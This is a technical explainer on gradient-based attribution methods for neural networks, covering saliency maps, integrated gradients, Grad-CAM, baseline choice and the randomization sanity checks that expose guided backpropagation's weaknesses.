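# Locating concepts in neural networks with gradient-based attribution, and where it fails

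## What would it mean to locate a concept with a gradient?

Gradient-based attribution methods are used to work out which parts of an input or a neural network matter for the network's output. They all start from the gradient, which is the list of rates at which one output number changes as each input value, or each value inside the network, changes slightly. A saliency map shows the rates for an image's pixels as a picture. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate which internal parts of a language model contribute to its answer.

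Many researchers go further and read a high score as a sign that a concept acts at that place. A concept here is a property that a person can name, such as stripes, a language or deception, and that a network may detect and use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on what trained networks learn and how they compute, also includes concepts that people have no word for, though it notes that most work concerns the ones people readily understand. Whether a gradient can support this inference depends on what a gradient measures and on what someone wants to know when asking where a concept is.

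### Networks and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the products, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Without these nonlinear functions, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. A common one is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. An activation is the value, or vector of values, that a part of the network computes for a given input. After training, the weights are fixed, while the activations depend on the input.

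The last layer produces a logit, or raw score, for each class or word-piece the network can output. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. Attribution methods often use the logit instead of the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early study of saliency maps for image classifiers, explains that the probability of "dog" can rise merely because the scores for other classes fall, so using the logit keeps the attribution focused on "dog" itself.

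Training uses gradients to set the weights. Backpropagation starts at the output and works back through the layers, multiplying rates of change, until it has the rate for every weight in the network. Training then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The same backward pass can also give the rates for activations and for the input. Simonyan and colleagues hold the weights fixed and continue the pass back to the image, which gives a rate for every pixel in one backward pass. Changing the pixels one at a time would require a separate run of the network for each. At a ReLU, the rate passes back unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive and becomes zero otherwise.

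Most current language models are transformers, which handle text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each place in the sequence, called a token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all layers so far. The stream does no processing of its own, but layers pass information to later layers through it. An attention head takes information from the stream at one position and adds it to the stream at another, while layers called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each position separately. A final weight matrix converts the stream into logits. The paper also explains that information added by a layer stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, which will be important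 below.

### A gradient worked by hand

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, use about the smallest example possible, a function of two inputs:

f = w1·x1 + w2·x2

If x1 grows by a small amount, f grows by w1 times that amount. For x2 the factor is w2, so the gradient is (w1, w2). Suppose w1 = 3 and w2 = −2. The output is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 30 at (10, 0), but the gradient is (3, −2) at every input because it depends only on the weights. At (10, 0), x2 contributes nothing to the output, yet its component of the gradient is still −2. Even in this linear function, the output's sensitivity to an input and that input's contribution to the output are separate quantities.

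Adding a ReLU makes the output 3·x1 − 2·x2 when that sum is positive and zero when it is negative. At (1, 1) the sum is 1 and the gradient is (3, −2) as before. At (1, 2) the sum is −1, so the output is zero and the gradient is (0, 0). The weights are the same at both points, but whether they appear in the gradient now depends on the input.

The second case also shows that a gradient describes the output only near the current input. Raising x1 by 0.1 from (1, 2) brings the sum to −0.7, and the output stays at zero, as the gradient predicts. Raising x1 by 1 brings the sum to 2, so the output rises to 2, although the gradient predicts no change.

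A large ReLU network behaves like many copies of this example at once. For a given input, each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero. As long as that pattern holds, the whole network is a single linear function, and the gradient gives its weights. Simonyan and colleagues justify their saliency maps similarly. They argue that in a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight defines the pixel's importance. A deep classifier is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the gradient gives that function's weights.

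### Three things that "where" can mean

Asking where an image classifier has its concept of stripes could be a question about input, information or influence. The question about input is which pixels trigger the concept. In a photograph of a zebra, these would presumably be the pixels showing the animal's flank. The question about information is which activations an observer could use to tell whether stripes are present. Researchers usually answer it with a probe, a small separate classifier that learns to predict the property from the activations. The question about influence is through which activations the stripes change the network's output, and answering it requires altering activations and observing the output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) makes a similar distinction, listing probing, attribution and causal intervention as separate approaches, and warns that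 a network may contain usable information that it doesn't use.

A toy network from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the questions about trigger, information and influence can have different answers. The network adds three whole numbers, i, j and k. It has three hidden units, called A, B and C here, and the output weights are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C.

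| Hidden unit | What it computes | Value on input (1, 2, 3) | Gradient of the output for this unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | i + j | 3 | 0 |
| B | i + j + k | 6 | 1 |
| C | k | 3 | 0 |

If the concept is "the sum of the first two numbers", its triggers are the inputs i and j. The information is in unit A, from which a probe can read the sum without error. But A has no influence on the output, because its output weight is zero. The inputs i and j affect the output only through unit B, which mixes their sum with k, so the sum can't be read from B alone. For example, the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (4, 1, 1) both give B the value 6, but their first two numbers add up to 3 and 5 respectively.

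The gradient of the output with respect to the hidden units measures their influence on the output, not the information they carry. At A, this gradient is zero for every input. The gradient was also zero in the ReLU example, but there a larger change affected the output. A zero gradient on a single input is not enough to tell these two cases apart.

The result also depends on which quantity we differentiate. The gradient of the output with respect to the inputs is (1, 1, 1), which does not show that the network treats i and j as a pair anywhere. The gradient of unit A's activation with respect to the inputs is (1, 1, 0), which identifies the triggers exactly. But to know to compute this gradient, we must already know that A represents the concept.

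Trained networks show the same split. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers, which process image patches as tokens, on an object-counting task. In the final layer, probes could read the count with high accuracy from the tokens covering the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations with ones from another run no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the object tokens' activations flipped predictions, although probes recovered little about the count. The middle-layer result is hard to interpret on its own, because the swap shows that a token matters but not whether it carries the count or some intermediate signal.

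The final-layer result is less surprising if information stays in the residual stream until a layer removes it, because some will then remain after its last use. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold such "leftover" information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar finding from experiments that split activations into sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in activation space found by a separately trained network. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a readable meaning. A probe puts weight on many such features. Switching off features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output substantially more than switching off the same number of features that only the probe relied on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes to generate hypotheses, which must then be confirmed with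 interventions or other probing methods.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes features that mainly respond to the input from those that mainly affect the output, and links success in steering a model (changing its activations to influence its behaviour) to which kind is chosen. For example, a feature that reliably activates on French text may not be the one that makes a model write French.

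### What kind of fact a gradient is

When a network runs, it computes activations and logits and holds each in memory at some moment. An ordinary run doesn't compute the gradient, so an observer has to calculate it separately by backpropagation. The gradient describes a hypothetical change, namely how the output would have responded if one activation had been slightly higher and everything else that feeds into the computation had stayed the same.

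A gradient is still a definite fact about the network. A glass on a shelf is fragile because of how it is made, although nothing has struck it. Likewise, the weights and the activations of the current run determine the gradient, so running the same network on the same input gives the same gradient.

Geiger and colleagues spell out the causal side of this. By definition, the rate for one value is the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of

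(F(x with that value raised by ε) − F(x)) / ε

The difference on the top line is the effect on the output F of raising one value by ε while the others stay fixed, which statisticians call an individual causal effect. A gradient therefore measures a causal effect, but only for vanishingly small changes. Geiger and colleagues make this point about integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path between two inputs. They contrast it with probing, which measures correlation and can succeed on a unit that has no effect on the output, such as A in the toy network.

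For a function with many outputs, the Jacobian is the table of such rates for every pair of input and output values. Recent work on language models uses it in this hypothetical sense. The Jacobian lens translates the residual stream at a given layer into tokens, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes it as replacing all later layers with a linear map. The map is computed from how a small change in the activation shifts the residual stream at the last layer, averaged over many prompts and token positions. The lens outputs tokens that the activation tends to push the model toward, whether or not the model produces them.

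### Two expectations

In the classic statement of this hope, Simonyan and colleagues wrote that one can expect the pixels with the largest rates to correspond to the object's location, because those pixels need the least change to affect the class score the most. In the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, an image recognition contest, they used saliency maps to draw boxes around objects, with a network trained only on class labels and never on marked positions. Their error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, is respectable given that training. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a colour-based segmentation step turned the maps into object outlines and must have contributed to the result. Finding an object in a picture also shows, at best, what triggers the network's response. The larger hope is that gradients reveal what a network has learned, including the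 concepts inside it.

The opposing view is that a gradient shows only sensitivity. Barez and colleagues hold that saliency maps can highlight influential regions of an image but do not show how the model represents the pixels in its activations or uses them from layer to layer. A second toy network by Geiger and colleagues illustrates this. It adds four numbers, with one hidden unit summing the first pair and another summing the second. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), both units have the value 7 and the output is 14. The gradient is 1 for each unit and integrated gradients assigns 7 to each, so the scores do not distinguish the units even though they sum different numbers. Geiger and colleagues consider this a limit on what one number per unit can express, not a defect of the method.

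The two expectations lead to partly different predictions. If gradients reveal learned concepts, a description built from them should break down when the trained weights are replaced with random ones, and it should find a feature that experimenters have planted. A description that survives randomization cannot be about what the network learned in training. But a description that breaks down is much weaker evidence that gradients reveal concepts, because in the two-input linear example the gradient follows the weights perfectly even though there is no concept to find.

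The disagreement narrows once we define what it means to find a concept. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space whose activity both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. A gradient gives direct evidence about causal relevance, at least for small changes. Testing whether the activity predicts the concept requires something else, such as labelled examples of the concept, because a gradient of 3 at some neuron doesn't show whether the neuron has anything to do with stripes.

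## How do saliency maps and integrated gradients assign importance?

Input-attribution methods score every element of an input, such as each pixel of an image, for its contribution to one output. Researchers developed most of the methods below because earlier maps were noisy, looked the same for every class, or gave a score of zero to inputs that clearly mattered.

### Plain gradients

A colour pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so backpropagation to the image gives three rates per pixel. To get a single score, Simonyan and colleagues ignored the signs and kept the largest of the three:

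score of a pixel = max(|∂S/∂red|, |∂S/∂green|, |∂S/∂blue|)

S is the logit of the class, and ∂S/∂red is the rate at which it changes with the pixel's red value.

Without signs, the map no longer separates evidence for the class from evidence against it, as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. On photographs, the sign may be of little use anyway. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background would have negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background positive ones, though both are evidence for "ball".

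### Gradient times input

In the linear example f = 3·x1 − 2·x2, the gradient at (10, 0) gives x2 a score of −2 although x2 adds nothing to the output. Multiplying each rate by the input's own value removes this fault:

score of input i = x_i · ∂S/∂x_i

The scores are now 30 and 0, and they add up to the output. Ancona and colleagues credit this method, multiplying the gradient by the input, to Shrikumar and colleagues (2016), who proposed it to make maps sharper, but argue that there is a better reason to use it. Suppose a model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times the amount in a first investment plus 10 times the amount in a second. The gradient, (1.05, 10), correctly shows that the next dollar should go into the second. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the investments contribute $105,000 and $10,000 to the final capital, so the ranking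 reverses.

The extra sharpness is harder to interpret because, as Smilkov and colleagues note, multiplying the gradient by the image can copy an edge from the photograph into the map even if the gradient has no edge there.

### Changing the backward pass

Other researchers altered backpropagation to get a cleaner picture of what activates a unit in convolutional image classifiers. These networks slide small filters across an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations showing where the filter's pattern occurs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, built a "deconvnet" that runs such a network in reverse. They set all but one activation in a layer to zero, then carry the remaining signal back to the pixels layer by layer.

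Simonyan and colleagues showed that a deconvnet matches ordinary backpropagation except at the ReLUs. Backpropagation blocks the signal where the ReLU's input was negative in the forward run, while a deconvnet blocks it where the signal itself is negative, regardless of the forward input. Zeiler and Fergus chose this rule to keep the reconstructed activations non-negative, since activations are never negative after a ReLU.

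Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which applies both blocks, in *Striving for Simplicity*. They had found that deconvnets gave no recognisable structure for the higher layers of their network, which lacked the pooling layers that deconvnets rely on for position information. The table shows what each rule passes back through one ReLU.

| Forward input | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
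|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pictures are crisp, which Springenberg and colleagues attribute to removing the influence of neurons that lower the activation of the unit under study. But those neurons help compute the network's output. The result is also no longer a gradient, as the researchers acknowledge, so it doesn't measure the effect of any small change to the image. The next section reports what happens to these maps when the weights are random.

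### Grad-CAM

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) objected that guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture for "cat" as for "dog" in a photograph containing both. Their method, gradient-weighted class activation mapping, uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. They expected this layer to offer the best compromise because its filters respond to high-level content, such as object parts, and its activations still form a grid that corresponds to positions in the image.

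The method first averages the gradient of the class logit over all positions of each feature map A_k, which gives the map a single weight. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero:

weight_k = average over positions of ∂S/∂A_k

Grad-CAM map = ReLU(sum over k of weight_k · A_k)

Suppose one feature map has the value 4 at the top left and a weight of 0.5, and another has the value 3 at the bottom right and a weight of −1, with zeros elsewhere. The weighted sum is 2 at the top left and −3 at the bottom right, and the ReLU keeps the 2 and sets the −3 to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues remove the negative values because they probably belong to other classes in the picture.

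In a test that drew boxes around ImageNet objects using the network VGG-16, Grad-CAM's error for the top predicted class was 56.5%, against 61.1% for plain gradients. Both methods used the same network, so the gap comes from the maps and from how each method turned its map into a box. Grad-CAM's map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells in VGG-16, so it can cover a cat without showing whether the stripes or the ears mattered. To recover the detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map by the one from guided backpropagation, and they call the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

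### SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps of photographs look like scattered dots. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the dots appear because the gradient varies sharply with tiny changes to the image, though the dots might instead faithfully show which pixels the network uses. They gradually added a very small amount of noise to one image and tracked the gradient for a single pixel. The gradient changed considerably, even though the first and last images looked identical to a person and the network classified every image along the way correctly.

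Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad map = (1/n) · sum of the gradient maps at x + noise_1, …, x + noise_n

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little further change beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. The maps look cleaner, but they judged them by eye because nobody knew which pixels the network used. They also describe their explanation as a conjecture.

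The noise SmoothGrad adds also pushes some pixel values outside the valid range, so part of the average comes from inputs that could never be images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to these samples and estimates its proportion at up to about 12.6%.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

None of these methods solves the problem of saturation, where the output has levelled off and the gradient is near zero although the input matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a network of one input and one ReLU:

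f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2, the ReLU's input is −1, so the output is 1 and the gradient is 0. The gradient and gradient times input (2 · 0 = 0) therefore both give x no credit, although x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0.

SmoothGrad barely helps here. If x ranges from 0 to 2, noise at 20% of that range has a standard deviation of 0.4, and fewer than 1% of the samples fall below 1, where the gradient is nonzero. Guided backpropagation also gives 0, even at x = 0.5, where the true gradient is 1. The output rises there because the ReLU's activation falls, so the gradient reaching the ReLU is −1, and guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to 0.

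Integrated gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information. It averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies the average by the distance each input has moved:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the one-ReLU network with x = 2 and x′ = 0, the line passes through every value from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. IG is therefore 2 · 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

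In practice, a program averages the gradient over a limited number of points. With five equally spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the example gives 0.8, and with 25 it gives 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the error within 5%, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000.

### Why the scores add up

That the score in the example equals the change in the output is no accident. IG satisfies completeness, which means that the scores of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′). To see why, let g(α) be the output at the point x′ + α·(x − x′) on the line. By the chain rule,

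g′(α) = sum over i of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i

with every rate taken at that point. Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the IG scores. The proof allows for kinks such as those of ReLUs, because the gradient fails to exist only at isolated places. Completeness also gives users a check on their computation. If the scores don't add up to the difference in output, they need more points.

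For a linear model F(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w at every point of the line, so its average is w as well. Therefore

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · w_i

Adebayo and colleagues print w/2 instead of w for the linear case. This must be a slip, because it violates completeness. For f = 3·x1 − 2·x2 at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the correct scores are 3 and −2, which add up to the output of 1. Halving the weights would give 1.5 and −1, which add up to 0.5. With a zero baseline, IG on a linear model is the same as gradient times input, and Ancona and colleagues prove that several other attribution methods also give the same scores in this case.

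### What the axioms require

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms, properties that any good attribution should have, because they could not find a satisfactory experiment. When a map looks wrong, the network or the method may be at fault, and a test that deletes pixels produces unnatural images on which the output might fall for unrelated reasons. They base their argument on two axioms:

- Sensitivity: if an input and a baseline differ in a single element and the outputs differ, that element must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient violates this in the saturation example. IG can't violate it, since by completeness the one differing element receives the entire difference.
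- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every possible input must get the same attributions, however each network computes its output.

DeepLIFT, a method from Shrikumar and colleagues that also handles saturation, violates the invariance axiom. It works backwards through the network, but at each nonlinearity it replaces the gradient with the average slope between the baseline's activation and the actual one. This takes one backward pass, and Ancona and colleagues found that it often approximates IG closely. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a related method, redistributes the output score backwards layer by layer. Ancona and colleagues also show that a common version, ε-LRP, amounts to replacing the gradient at each nonlinearity with the ratio of the nonlinearity's output to its input. For ReLUs that ratio equals the gradient, so in a ReLU network ε-LRP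 is the same as gradient times input.

A pair of small networks from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how DeepLIFT breaks the axiom:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The functions f and g always give the same output, which is 1 at (3, 1). With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives x1 and x2 scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in f but 2 and −1 in g. Integrated gradients gives them 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

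Whether implementation invariance is desirable depends on what someone wants to know. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that the axiom requires attributions to ignore every aspect of the implementation, including the architecture. If one network has a unit for stripes and another computes exactly the same outputs without one, IG must give them identical pixel maps. A pixel map from IG can therefore show which inputs a network's output depends on, but not whether the network represents a concept internally.

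Many methods satisfy both axioms. IG is a path method, meaning that it averages gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, and every path method satisfies completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Methods that average over several paths can also treat them equally. One of these, the Shapley value from game theory, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages their effects. For the function min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, IG gives all the credit to x1, while the Shapley value gives each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other somewhat subjective. A later section covers proofs that complete methods can mislead more seriously.

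Occlusion covers part of the input and measures the drop in the output. It needs no gradients, but it can miss inputs that substitute for each other. For example, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) outputs 1 at (1, 1). Setting either input to zero leaves the output at 1, so occlusion scores both at zero, while IG from a zero baseline gives each 0.5. Ancona and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained networks. Occluding one element at a time better identified the few most important elements, while IG better predicted the effect of removing many together.

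The best practical evidence for IG in the 2017 paper may be a bug that the method exposed. In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms got identical scores despite having different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the architecture, which didn't fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients (IG) explains the difference between a model's output on an input and its output on a baseline, so its scores depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black image. For text, they replace the word vectors with zeros. A near-zero output isn't enough by itself, because someone could construct an image of a microscope that scores zero for "elephant". If that image were the baseline, traces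 of the microscope might appear in the explanation.

But black can itself be a signal. Consider an image with two pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and a detector for a dark object on a bright background:

F = background pixel − object pixel

On the input (1, 0), a black object on white, the output is 1. The model is linear with weights 1 and −1, so the IG scores are (x_i − x′_i)·w_i.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of background pixel | Score of object pixel |
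|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A black baseline gives the black object no attribution, because its pixel is the same in the baseline and the input, while a white baseline gives it all the attribution. Every row satisfies completeness and every baseline has an output of zero, so we can't use either criterion to tell which map is right. Smilkov and colleagues observe that gradient times input also gives black pixels no attribution, since a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0.

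Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, compared baselines on a classifier trained on ImageNet. They tried single colours, blurred copies of the input, random noise and averages over training images, and the maps changed visibly with the choice. A single-colour baseline assigns no importance to pixels of that colour, and a blurred copy assigns little to smooth areas, which blurring hardly alters. Sturmfels and colleagues found no baseline that was best in general. Tests that delete the top-ranked pixels don't settle which is best, because the tester must choose what to replace those pixels with, which is the same problem as choosing a baseline.

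Averaging over several baselines makes the scores depend less on any single baseline, but they still depend on which baselines are chosen. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) gives the matching form of completeness, in which the scores add up to the output minus the mean output over the baselines. In the two-pixel example, averaging over black and white gives each pixel 0.5 because the two baselines are weighted equally. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on such assumptions and that researchers should report the baseline along with the map.

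### Tokens in language models

A language model represents each input token as a vector called an embedding, and the gradient contains one rate of change for each value in that vector. Researchers have to combine these rates into one score per token, for instance by taking the length of the gradient vector.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, build on this approach. They consider the final vector from which the model computes its logits, and measure how far a small change in a token's embedding can move that vector in a chosen direction. One backward pass gives the scores of all tokens. They use three directions:

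- Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of one chosen word. This is the plain gradient method applied to text.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction that most changes the model's probabilities for all words together. It suits translation, where several next words may be equally good.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final vector itself. Moving along it makes the prediction more or less confident.

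In one example, Semantic Scope traces the prediction that a person is "liberal" to the word "Columbia" in the prompt, and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". Liu and colleagues present this as a way to look for political bias in the small model LLaMA-3.2.

They also tested the scores on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using one dataset of English passages and one of German-to-English translations. For each method, they replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The best of their three scopes significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

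IG did less well against an older method, gradient times input, which beat it in seven of the 12 combinations, tied in two and did worse in three, although several of the gaps are tiny. On the English passages with the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA, the aggregate drop was 1.12 for gradient times input, 0.69 for IG and 0.23 for tokens chosen at random. Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, but this test depends on their ranking, so a method that satisfies completeness need not do better on the test. Liu and colleagues used only 20 points for IG, far fewer than the 2017 translation model needed, and more points might have helped. The test also replaces removed tokens with zero vectors, which correspond to no real token, so part of any drop may come from the unnatural input.

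Transformers often direct a lot of attention to the first tokens of a text regardless of their content, an effect known as an attention sink. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the high token scores early in their examples to this effect. Like a pixel map, a high score for "Columbia" also doesn't show how the model internally links the word to "liberal".

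## Do the maps change when the trained weights are destroyed?

If replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers doesn't change the saliency map for a photograph, the map can't have depended on anything the network learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues based two tests on this argument, and found that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed them.

One test randomizes the weights, and the other randomizes the training labels so that the network doesn't learn the real connection between images and classes. Both follow the logic of randomization tests in statistics, which compare a real experiment with one in which the experimenter has deliberately broken the relationship of interest.

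Sarpong and Commey note that a method can pass both tests and still be uninformative in practice, so passing is weaker evidence than failing. Adebayo and colleagues argue that a map that looks the same for a trained and a random network can't help someone debug the network, though it might still reveal something about the architecture. Architecture alone can have a large effect. For example, some networks can remove noise from an image after training on only that image.

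### How the tests work

Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, along with a small convolutional network and a multi-layer perceptron, which has no filters and treats an image as a list of pixel values. They trained the two smaller networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

The main version of the weight test, cascading randomization, replaces the network's weights with random values one layer at a time. It starts at the top, with the layer that computes the logits, and works down until the whole network is random. For Inception v3 this took 17 steps, each of which randomized one more block of layers. After each step, the researchers recomputed the map for the same image and compared it with the original map.

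The first step, randomizing the top layer, turns the logit for "bird" into a random mixture of features that the lower layers still detect as before. A map that explains the "bird" score should therefore change early, while most of the network is still intact.

In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others, which shows how much a map depends on each layer. They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution, and got the same results with a uniform distribution.

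For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7, and trained networks on the shuffled data until training accuracy exceeded 95%. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, a network can reach this accuracy only by memorizing the images, and its accuracy on new images stays at chance. They then compared these networks' maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images. They give CT scans as an example. If the map for a scan stays the same when the network is trained on random diagnoses, the map doesn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

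### Measuring the change

Two maps can agree in their outlines and disagree in almost everything else, so the result depends on how we compare them. Adebayo and colleagues used four measures, each of which is 1 for identical maps and should be near 0 for unrelated ones:

- Signed Spearman correlation ranks the pixels from the most negative score to the most positive and compares the two rankings. It falls if evidence for the class turns into evidence against it.
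- Absolute Spearman correlation ranks the pixels by the size of their scores and ignores the signs. It stays high as long as the same pixels stand out.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two maps.
- HOG correlation, short for histograms of oriented gradients, compares the directions of edges in each part of the maps. The gradients in this name are changes in brightness across a picture and have nothing to do with the network's output.

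A small example shows how far the first two can diverge. Suppose an image has four pixels with the values 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1) in the trained network and (1, 1, −1, −1) in a randomized one. Gradient times input then gives the scores 8, −4, 2 and −1 in the trained network and 8, 4, −2 and −1 in the randomized one. The absolute scores match, so their rank correlation is 1, but the signed rank correlation is 0.2. A picture of the absolute scores would look the same for both networks, although the second pixel counts against the class in the trained network and for it in the randomized one.

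To see what a low value looks like, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. For plain gradients, IG and gradient times input, the average on every measure was within 0.005 of zero. Noise is a weak baseline, though, because it shares no outlines with the photograph. Two maps of the same photograph may resemble each other more than either resembles noise, even if the networks that produced them have nothing in common.

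### Which maps changed

The plain gradient passed. Its maps changed as the randomization moved down the network. Its maps and SmoothGrad's also differed substantially between models trained on true labels and models trained on shuffled labels.

Grad-CAM passed as well, and its maps became more fragmented when the network had trained on shuffled labels. But on Inception v3, SSIM for Grad-CAM stayed high, close to the values for the two methods that failed, so the pass depends on other evidence, including how the maps look. SSIM may have stayed high because Grad-CAM's enlarged maps are smooth, and smooth maps often match in small windows. The comparison with noise didn't include Grad-CAM, so it doesn't show what a low SSIM would be for such maps.

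Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test on every architecture and dataset. Their maps did not change no matter how much of the network was random, and randomizing any single layer also left them almost the same. Guided Grad-CAM combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, whose maps do change, so the detail from guided backpropagation must dominate.

Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones and made a guided backpropagation map for one X-ray. They then replaced all the network's weights with random ones and made the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not tell from the second map that the network had learned nothing about bones. Other researchers had already used guided backpropagation in a system for finding shadows in ultrasound images.

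Training on shuffled labels visibly changed the guided backpropagation maps, but the new maps still marked plausible-looking parts of the image. For a handwritten 0, most of the digit still had positive scores, although the network had never learned what a 0 looks like.

IG and gradient times input are harder to judge. In the maps for one photograph of a junco, a small bird, a viewer can still make out the bird after several blocks of the network have been randomized. The absolute correlation, SSIM and HOG all reflect this similarity. But the signed correlation falls to about zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomized, and on Inception v3 its curves for these two methods coincide with the curve for the plain gradient. In the label test, too, the signs change but the shape of the object remains. This is clearest on MNIST, where the background pixels are zero and so get a score of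 zero from any network.

Whether these two methods pass therefore depends on how someone reads the maps. The signs depend on the trained weights, so a reader can learn something about the network from them. But someone who looks only at which pixels stand out could mistake a map from a network trained on shuffled labels for a real explanation. The shape of the maps comes largely from multiplying by the input, as the next section explains.

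### The edge detector

An edge detector marks places in an image where the brightness changes sharply. It uses no network or training data, so nobody would expect its output to explain a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues ran one on three photographs and compared the results with saliency maps from Inception v3. Some pairs looked strikingly similar. Measured by SSIM, the maps most like the edge detector's output came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the same methods whose maps barely changed under randomization.

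Adebayo and colleagues also multiplied a photograph by the edge detector's output, which blacks out everything except the edges, and made saliency maps of the result. For guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, these maps looked much like the maps of the original photograph. The researchers take this as a sign that saliency methods mostly use the edges of an image.

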